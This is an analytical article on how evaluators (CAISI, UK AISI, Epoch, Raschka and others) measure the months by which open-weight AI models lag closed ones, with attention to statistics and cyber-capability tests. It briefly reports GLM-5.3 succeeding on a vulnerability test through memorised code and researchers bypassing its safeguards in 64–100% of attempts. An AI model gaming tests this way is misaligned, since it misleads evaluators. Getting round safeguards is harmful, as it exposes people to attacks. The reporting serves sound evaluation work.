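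NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions they represent, and CAISI does not say which kind of result its interval describes. Claims about capability are normally about the larger set. They need a wider interval, because a different sample of questions might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the larger set. In the same work, NIST recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their statistics. CAISI's May evaluation, published less than three months later, gives the formula and the weights but not the method for calculating the intervals.

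IRT also assumes that once a model's ability is known, success on one task gives no further information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that tasks often violate this assumption when they share material or reward the same narrow trick. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in the same JavaScript engine, so a model that learns one technique may do better on many of them. If the results on any two flaws had a correlation of 0.1 after allowing for ability, the 41 tasks would provide about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the correct interval would be more than twice as wide.

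UK AISI has developed a statistical framework, HiBayES, for data like this, where attempts are grouped by task and tasks by domain. The institute warns that ordinary methods can overestimate or underestimate capability because they don't track uncertainty at each level. Neither the May evaluation nor the K3 assessment mentions adjusting for related tasks.

Outsiders could check most of this if CAISI released each model's result on each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data are needed to find faulty tasks and test whether a benchmark measures one thing. With these data, a researcher could fit slopes, change the weights, or recalculate the gap without PortBench. CAISI could keep its private tasks secret by releasing a grid of results that identifies tasks only by number.

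## How a score gap becomes a lag in months, and when it widens

It is hard to tell from a gap of 460 capability points how soon a downloadable model will be able to do what GPT-5.5 does. CAISI and UK AISI therefore also state the gap in months, as the time since the frontier first reached the open-weight model's level. To estimate this lag, CAISI draws trend lines through its scores, while UK AISI looks for an older closed model with similar results.

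### CAISI's trend lines

CAISI sorts frontier models into an American set and a Chinese set and plots their capability scores against their release dates. It fits a straight line to each set by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how many months after the American line the Chinese line reaches the same score.

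In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gives two details missing from its May evaluation of V4 Pro. The lines start with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning then. Each line has a shaded band around it containing the other straight lines that would fit the data. CAISI rejects, at the 95% confidence level, any straight line that leaves the band at any point.

With straight lines, the conversion from points to months is a division:

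lag in months = score gap ÷ points the American line gains per month

CAISI matched V4 Pro, which scored 800 points, with GPT-5 but did not publish GPT-5's score. If GPT-5 also scored 800, the frontier rose 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI (2026) lists their release dates as 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, 8.5 months apart, so the frontier gained about 54 points a month. V4 Pro came out at about the same time as GPT-5.5, so its lag was 460 ÷ 54, or about 8.5 months. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about half a month.

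The average combines two very different rates. Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, scored 999. On these figures, the frontier gained about 33 points a month in the six months before Opus 4.6 and about 100 a month in the eleven weeks after it. V4 Pro's score falls in the range the frontier covered during the slower period, when 28 points correspond to nearly a month.

A straight line cannot follow a change like this. If we fit one to these three American models, it rises 50 points a month and reaches 800 about two weeks after GPT-5's release, which gives V4 Pro a lag of 8.1 months. If we leave out GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, the line runs from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and rises only 33 points a month, but the lag hardly changes, at 8.5 months.

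A reader can judge whether the gap is widening by comparing the slopes of the two lines. A Chinese line that rose 40 points a month would be catching up with the American line if that line ended at Opus 4.6, but falling behind if it ended at GPT-5.5. CAISI's actual line goes back to o1 and includes more models, so a single release would change its slope less.

The Chinese line probably has few data points too. CAISI's broad evaluations up to May cover five Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, and V4 Pro. If the line were fitted to only those five, V4 Pro would have more than three times as much influence on the slope as Kimi K2 Thinking, because it came out much later than the others. Raising V4 Pro's score by 100 points would make the line steeper by about 6 points a month. The stretch before V4 Pro was nearly flat, since CAISI had judged Kimi K2 Thinking only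 a modest improvement on V3.1. A stronger Chinese model that CAISI had not tested by April would therefore have made the most difference at the late end of the line, where the slope is most sensitive.

### Matching an older model

UK AISI's method looks for an older closed model with comparable results on the same tasks, so it doesn't need a trend line. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies a more exact rule to a commercial index. He measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

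An exact matching rule helps because the closed frontier advances in steps, and an open-weight model's score usually falls between two of them. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that V4 Pro is "somewhere between" GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's narrow tasks. Under Raschka's rule, the match is Opus 4.5 and the lag is five months. A rule that picked the last frontier model V4 Pro had beaten would match it to GPT-5, giving a lag of 8.5 months. Interpolating halfway between the two would give a little under seven months. UK AISI, which sets no threshold for a match, chose Opus 4.5.

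Statistical error can make it even less certain which closed model an open-weight model matches. In Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). However, all three models' intervals extend much further above the score than below it, which suggests that the models share much of the error. The uncertainty about which model is better is therefore probably smaller than the intervals imply.

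Matching also understates the lag if the older model was already behind the frontier when it came out, as Sonnet 4.5 was.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Raschka calculated that it was 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither its score nor that of the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears, so it is lowest at release. If the same model is still the best open-weight model four months later, the lag is four months longer than the figure measured at release.

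### Points and months can move in opposite directions

When both lines are straight, the lag changes each month by 1 minus the ratio of the open-weight pace to the closed pace. The next table applies this formula starting from V4 Pro's position, 460 points and 8.5 months behind a frontier that gains 54 points a month. In the last three rows, the pace changes over time.

| What happens over the next year | Score gap after a year | Lag after a year |
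|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models gain 40 points a month | 628 | 11.6 months |
| Open-weight models gain 54 points a month | 460 | 8.5 months |
| Open-weight models gain 70 points a month | 268 | 5.0 months |
| Both sides double their pace on the same day | 460 | 4.3 months |
| Closed models double their pace at once, open-weight models 8.5 months later | 920 | 8.5 months |
| Closed models double their pace at once, open-weight models 4 months later | 676 | 6.3 months |

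At 40 points a month, open-weight models lose about three months a year. At an equal and steady pace, nothing changes.

When progress accelerates, the score gap and the lag in months can change differently. If both sides speed up together, the lag halves even though open-weight models are no closer in capability, because closed models now cover 460 points in half the time. If open-weight developers speed up by the same amount after the usual delay, the lag stays the same and the score gap doubles. In the last row, the score gap widens while the lag shrinks.

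UK AISI found that the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. It also saw rapid progress at the closed frontier up to February 2026, and faster progress would shorten the lag even if open-weight models were as far behind in ability as before. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the narrowing came from this effect without the unpublished 2025 scores. The blogger thezvi, whose median guess put Kimi K3 six months behind, described the same effect in *On Kimi K3*: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

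By CAISI's scores, the odds of solving a given task rose about 4.5-fold in the eleven weeks between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They had roughly tripled in the six months before that.

### Did CAISI report a widening gap?

On CAISI's May chart, the American line climbs more steeply than the Chinese one, so the vertical gap between them widens towards the right. In the text, CAISI writes that V4 Pro is about 8 months behind and that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly 8 months, but it does not say that the gap is growing.

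If scores follow two straight lines and the leading line is steeper, the lag in months grows along with the gap in points, so the lag cannot be exactly constant. With slopes of 54 and 40 points a month, a lag of 8.5 months in April 2026 would have been 5.4 months a year earlier.

Acceleration could explain how CAISI found both an 8-month lag and a widening gap. If Chinese models always matched American models 8 months later, and progress became much faster in early 2026, American scores would already have risen sharply while Chinese scores had yet to do so. Straight lines fitted to the two sets of scores would then diverge, even though the lag had stayed the same. The jump between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 fits this account, but no one can test it properly unless CAISI publishes the scores behind the chart.

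CAISI could also publish the two slopes with their margins of error. Without those figures, readers can still use the bands on its July chart for a rough check of whether the trends diverge. If two parallel lines fit, one inside each band, the data do not establish a divergence. CAISI does not report the result of such a test, and the caption of the May chart mentions no bands.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* goes further than CAISI's text by attributing to CAISI the claim that the gap "keeps widening". The claim is a fair description of CAISI's chart, but CAISI didn't write it. The article then contrasts the chart with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. This contrast is weaker than it looks because CAISI's chart measures odds and the index averages test scores, so the gap between two models could widen on the chart while staying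 the same on the index. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire was more careful and said that the gap "may also be widening".

The May chart is weak evidence that the lag is growing, and CAISI's shorter July figure for GLM-5.2 is likewise weak evidence that it is shrinking.

### One model, three lags

V4 Pro is the only model for which the two bodies' figures clearly differ.

| Test | Closest earlier closed model | V4 Pro's lag |
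|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five domains | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More than 7 months |

The choice between trend lines and matching explains almost none of the difference, since CAISI's trend lines and its match with GPT-5 both give about 8 months. The definition of the frontier doesn't explain it either, because all three rows compare V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with a closed American model.

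Subject matter probably explains part of the three-month difference. CAISI has not stated a cyber-only lag for V4 Pro, but it found GLM-5.2's lag about two months shorter on cyber tasks than overall, and UK AISI's narrow tasks gave the same cyber lag. If V4 Pro resembled GLM-5.2, subject matter would explain about two of the three months. It may explain less, because GLM-5.2's main advantage over V4 Pro in CAISI's tests was on the hacking puzzles.

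Even within cyber, the lag depends on the kind of task. UK AISI's two results for V4 Pro differ by at least two months. The longer lag, on the cyber range, is consistent with CAISI's larger overall figure, because CAISI's suite includes long agent tasks on which V4 Pro did badly. However, the range result is the weaker evidence of UK AISI's two.

The remaining possible explanation is rounding. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months apart, which is the whole difference between the two headline figures. If Clark is right that V4 Pro scored between them on the narrow tasks, UK AISI rounded up to the later model. If it had rounded down, it would have named GPT-5, as CAISI did.

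The subject tested and rounding could each account for half or more of the difference between the 5-month and 8-month estimates, and the published results do not show which matters more. V4 Pro's score on CAISI's cyber scale, with the date when American models first reached that score, would help to separate the two effects, as would UK AISI's success rates for V4 Pro, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Without those figures, the two estimates are compatible, and neither is a correction of the other.

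### A jump at the top

The April jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not affect the lags that UK AISI reported in July, because a match depends only on when closed models first reached the open-weight model's level. The jump did widen the point gap in CAISI's scores. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 and 460 behind GPT-5.5, but its match was GPT-5 in either case.

The jump affects the lag only once open-weight models have to match it. Suppose an open-weight model reaches Opus 4.6's 999 points in early June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6. A tester in June would report a four-month lag, however quickly later open-weight models improve. Those later models need another 261 points to match GPT-5.5. If they gain them as quickly as the closed models did, they match it in late August and the lag is still four months. If they gain 33 points a month, as the frontier did before February, they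 match it around the start of February 2027, and the lag has grown to just over nine months.

This is why UK AISI warns against reading its July result as a prediction. A direct comparison with the newest closed models, like the one UK AISI and CAISI made for Kimi K3, shows a jump immediately but doesn't give a lag in months.

### From a lag to a forecast

Some press coverage of the July study, such as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), treated the shorter lag as part of a continuing trend. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who said that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He compared ten months with four, the top of UK AISI's old range and the bottom of its new one. The midpoint fell less,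 from 8 months to 5.5, and two ranges are too few to show that a decline is exponential.

If the frontier keeps a steady pace, open-weight developers who are 5.5 months behind would have to make 17.5 months of frontier progress in 12 to catch up within a year. That is 46% faster than the closed developers. Their past pace may also not hold as they near the frontier, because a leader has to find new methods instead of copying ones that already work. thezvi calls the move from follower to leader "a big leap" and notes that people made a similar prediction about DeepSeek after it released R1 in 2025.

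Extending trend lines into the future can produce opposite forecasts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, fitted trends to METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then take the lead. On CAISI's May chart, they would never catch up, because the American line is steeper.

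The same Mozilla slopes imply a lag of more than nine months in September 2025 and about fourteen months in September 2024. Researchers could check those figures against the models of the time, and the forecast against later measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that UK AISI had placed 4 to 7 months behind. He used Epoch AI's cyber index instead of UK AISI's tasks, so the two figures do not form a trend. Still, his result does not support the prediction that the gap would soon vanish.

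## What measurements outside government show

Epoch AI, whose cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, also tracks general capability. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average, and in May 2026 it raised that estimate to four months. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, also from May, was eight months.

### Epoch's general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses a formula like CAISI's, but it predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task, and it gives every benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

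expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Epoch fits all three quantities to the known scores. A model without enough public results gets no score.

To convert points into months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by drawing new sets of benchmark scores at random from the real ones and refitting the index to each set. The closed model counted as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the refits. The lag averaged four months over the period.

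This rule favors open-weight models. A model that scores lower in 90% of the refits still counts as level, and noisier scores make the threshold easier to reach. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release and at least six by the end of May.

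The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart. The same scores can therefore give a lag of four, six or about eight months, depending on how they are converted to time.

The matching rule seems to account for about half of the difference between Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap and CAISI's estimate of eight months. Much of the rest probably comes from the tests. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. CAISI's choice of V4 Pro may also have contributed, since on 30 April Artificial Analysis gave that model 52 points on its index, 2 fewer than Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

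The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap was growing. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, while the later one covers five months. The gaps in points, 7 and then 8, are not comparable either, because Epoch AI's scores change between editions. In October, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May edition those models are less than 3 points apart.

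Open-weight models can also lag further behind in a particular skill than a general index shows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. Models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose steadily, that lag would equal about 36 percentage points.

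### Raschka's timeline

Because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index, Raschka based his December 2026 analysis on the company's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. He found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
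|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These lags are short partly because Raschka measures them at release, whereas Epoch's daily average also includes weeks when closed models move ahead and no new open-weight model appears.

The gap also varies widely by subject. If Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised, it did so 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. K3 therefore seems to have matched GPT-5.5 in general capability. On cyber tasks, however, CAISI and UK AISI found K3 well behind the leading closed models.

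Raschka's results also distinguish the gap between American and Chinese models from the gap between open and closed ones. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind. An organisation limited to American open-weight models would therefore have been about three months further behind than one that could also use Chinese ones.

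*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a similar rule to a June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's main index. On that index, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI matched the same model with the older GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months. Because the model and the kind of comparison are the same, the difference must come mainly from the tests and how each tester combines them.

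The chart also shows how much one release can change the result. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. R1 followed within weeks, and Raschka puts it a little over four months behind, although on a different index. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

Counting from public releases may also make Chinese developers seem less far behind than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies spend months testing a model before release, and that Chinese laboratories use that time to keep improving their own models' benchmark scores.

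### Cyber measurements in months

Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. According to Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, most of them measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known weakness. On this index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

The emphasis on exploits may explain why Epoch's lag for GLM-5.3 is longer than the four months UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Those tasks cover a wider range of skills, and exploit construction was one of GLM-5.2's weakest areas in CAISI's tests. The dates differ too. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the matching closed models came out in January or February, before the jump in April.

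A press report gives a shorter lag for GLM-5.3, but it may have confused the model with GLM-5.2. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it around four months behind. Both details match CAISI's July evaluation of GLM-5.2, which was still its latest listed evaluation of a single model in late November.

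Lyptus Research estimated from 291 cyber tasks that open models lagged closed models by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It measured time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks a model can handle. These had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag means that open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

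The Lyptus study also shows that such an estimate is sensitive to the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the measured doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than the gap between open and closed models. Giving the two sides different budgets could therefore reverse the result of a comparison.

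The security company Irregular offers a rougher comparison based on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. No publicly evaluated model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026, so K3 was roughly four to seven months behind. However, a single success depends partly on luck, and K3 solved nothing in Irregular's harder suite, in which models must find flaws in real software.

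GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. The Straits Times compares this with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

### Tests in which open-weight models came close or led

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym in the company's own results, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench.

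Z.ai had a commercial interest in the comparison, and a model can find known vulnerabilities through memory as well as skill. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may raise the scores of both open and closed models without explaining Z.ai's lead. The filters on closed models could also have lowered their scores if Z.ai tested the public versions.

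Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also found a small gap. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. If the Mythos model tested was Mythos Preview, from April, an open-weight model had nearly matched one of the April models within about four months. This is hard to reconcile with the longer lag Epoch found. Epoch's estimate uses more benchmarks and is probably the better guide to overall cyber ability.

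Two tests from November 2026 used newly built targets, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the open-weight models' success. Developers are building such tests because models master old ones quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

Vals AI, an evaluation company, built two simulated networks for AI models to attack. In one, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which retells a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, while GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to approved users, achieved about 81%.

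These percentages are averages over the two networks, according to The Geek. On the harder network, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). That gap of about 19 points is more than twice the 8-point gap between the averages. If Vals weighted the networks equally, DeepSeek must have led on the easier one by about 78% to 75%. As on UK AISI's range, one obstacle can block several later objectives, so a result from 31 linked objectives is less certain than one from 31 separate tasks.

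An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. The results do not show whether repeated attempts would let DeepSeek complete the objectives it missed.

Open-weight models led outright in a test by A Security. The company generated web applications with planted flaws and defences such as firewalls and limits on repeated requests, then ran its four-agent attack system with each model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM 5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86% per run. GLM 5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs.

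Each test environment contained 14 flaws, so 93% corresponds to 13 flaws and 86% to 12, and DeepSeek's lead over Gemini was one flaw per run. The test gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate, which removed much of the work of deciding where to look. The five closed models tested came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the results do not show how the open-weight models compare with Anthropic's. A Security sells the kind of system it tested and benefits if a cheap model can run such a system well.

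These results show that open-weight models can do well on targets they have never seen, at least when the task is fairly short or the scaffold provides some direction. They are consistent with the larger gaps on UK AISI's range and in Vals' harder scenario, where a model has to carry a long attack through several stages.

### The lags compared

The next table groups the published lags by subject and kind of task. It leaves out the Vals and A Security tests, which did not produce a lag in months.

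| Subject | Measurement | Date | Tasks | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | Mostly public | Average since January 2023 | 3 |
| General | UK AISI, Artificial Analysis data | December 2025 | Mostly public | First open model to match | 4 |
| General | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | Developer's choice | Match with closed models | 2 |
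| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Spring 2026 | Public | First to reach each score level | 4–6 |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | Mostly public | Daily average | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| General | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Mostly public | Match at release | 3.4 |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | Mixed | Match at release of weights | About 2–6 |
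| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Spring 2026 | Private | First to reach each score level | 8–10 |
| General | CAISI, V4 Pro | May 2026 | Public and private | Trend lines and match | 8 |
| General | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Public and private | Match | 6 |
| Long agent tasks | UK AISI, METR data | December 2025 | Partly private | First open model to match | Up to 8 |
| Long agent tasks | Mozilla, METR data | September 2026 | Partly private | Trend lines | 4.4 |
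| Spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | September 2026 | Epoch's own | One benchmark | 7 |
| Cyber | UK AISI | 2025 models | Internal | Unpublished | 6–10 |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Published data | Time horizon | 5.7 |
| Cyber, short tasks | UK AISI | July 2026 | AISI's own | Match | 4–5 |
| Cyber | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mostly public | Match | 4 |
| Cyber, simulated network | UK AISI, in The Decoder | July 2026 | AISI's own | Match | About 7 or more |
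| Cyber, mostly exploits | Epoch AI | October 2026 | About 15 benchmarks | Cyber index | 6–7 |

Sorted this way, most of the figures are consistent. On mostly public tests of general ability, the lag is usually two to six months. It is six to ten months in general comparisons that include private tests. In cyber, the lag is four to six months on short or mixed tasks and six months or more on exploits and simulated networks. CAISI's figure of eight months and UK AISI's of four to seven both agree with outside measurements of similar tasks.

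Mozilla's result fits least well. Mozilla used data from METR, as UK AISI had in December 2025, but found a lag little more than half as long. UK AISI had called its figure an upper bound, and Mozilla fitted trend lines to later data, so the two results do not show how much the gap narrowed.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because some measurements share data. UK AISI's four-month figure, the June chart and Raschka's timeline all rely on Artificial Analysis, and several of the others use the same benchmarks.

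The table is a better guide to the size of the lag than to whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch changed the period it averaged over, CAISI changed its benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis changed its index. UK AISI used similar cyber tests throughout and found a shorter lag, but it has not published its earlier scores.

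## What the gap is used to decide

Officials, developers and companies have used the gap between open-weight and closed models to decide how soon defenders must prepare, which weights to release, how the United States should compete with China and which model to buy. Knowing how many months open-weight models lag behind is rarely enough to make any of these decisions.

### Time to prepare

UK AISI treats the time open-weight models take to match closed models' cyber skills as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before a similar open-weight model makes the same capabilities available to attackers without the same safeguards. In July 2026, it called this window short.

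Anthropic had tried to create such a window. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the head start lasted between four and five months. That is not long, because attackers can use a vulnerability until someone has written a patch and users have installed it.

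The lag indicates how much time defenders have to prepare, but not what attacks to prepare for. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models in July, yet UK AISI and CAISI concluded from its one complete run of "The Last Ones" that it could attack small, weakly defended networks. If every model had been half as capable, K3 might have been the same number of months behind and posed no threat. A small company therefore needs to know whether any open-weight model can complete an attack on a network like its own. A well-defended bank needs to know the same about its network, which requires a harder test, such as Zero Energy.

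Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags differ by only two or three months, but they imply very different levels of danger. According to The Straits Times, NIST put the model about four months behind. That figure probably refers to GLM-5.3 and not GLM-5.2, because Fasano and colleagues mention a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities from 17 September, though NIST's home page for CAISI did not list it as the latest assessment in late November. Four months before GLM-5.3's August launch is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump. Barry's estimate of six to seven months goes back to January or February, before the jump.

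A model can also do harm when it is far behind the best models. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models had trailed the best closed models in every government cyber test. The case does not show how much the model contributed, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

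### A gap that developers can choose

The Indian Express reports that Moonshot AI aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills.

On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often (19% versus 9.5%). K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering apparently slowed the growth of Moonshot's cyber capabilities without reversing it. Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's result.

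If the result is right, part of K3.1 Pro's cyber lag is deliberate, so the lag is a poor guide to what Moonshot could have released. K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on Raschka's general index at release. A rival could keep the cyber data when training a model with the same general skills, so defenders who extrapolate from K3.1 Pro may expect the next dangerous model later than it arrives. Users can also train the missing skills back in, although this takes more work than removing a model's refusals.

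Moonshot's rule also allows more dangerous releases as closed models improve. In August 2026, no publicly tested model had solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it reliably. An open-weight model that solved Zero Energy half the time would probably have broken the rule in August but satisfied it a month later, despite being equally dangerous on both dates. A developer that always stays four months behind closed models never breaks the rule, however capable its models become.

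A fixed limit would avoid this. A developer could promise not to release the weights of any model that can complete a particular cyber range, regardless of what closed models can do. Such a limit might become too strict once defenders had fixed the weaknesses such a model could exploit, so the developer would need to state in advance what would justify raising it.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead of limiting the model's skills. It announced the model on 14 August and, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. This gave defenders about another half a month. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, and can keep that restriction indefinitely. The evaluation did not give GLM-5.3 robust safeguards.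 In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time.

Governments may also influence the gap. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover model weights, they could cause Chinese open-weight models to fall further behind in cyber skills while keeping pace in general skills.

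### What a release adds

A different way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the publication of weights at that time.

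The marginal risk from a new open-weight model depends heavily on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If attackers can easily get round them, an open-weight model that is months behind adds little, because better help is already available. If the safeguards hold, attackers can't use the closed models' most dangerous skills, and the new model should be compared with the best earlier open-weight model. For K3, the best earlier model was GLM-5.2, and K3 beat it on both cyber tests. UK AISI's lag measures only the distance to closed models, so it leaves out this comparison.

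The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not work on safeguarded Claude models, but they were testing their own company's product. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic could ban those accounts and improve its safeguards, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

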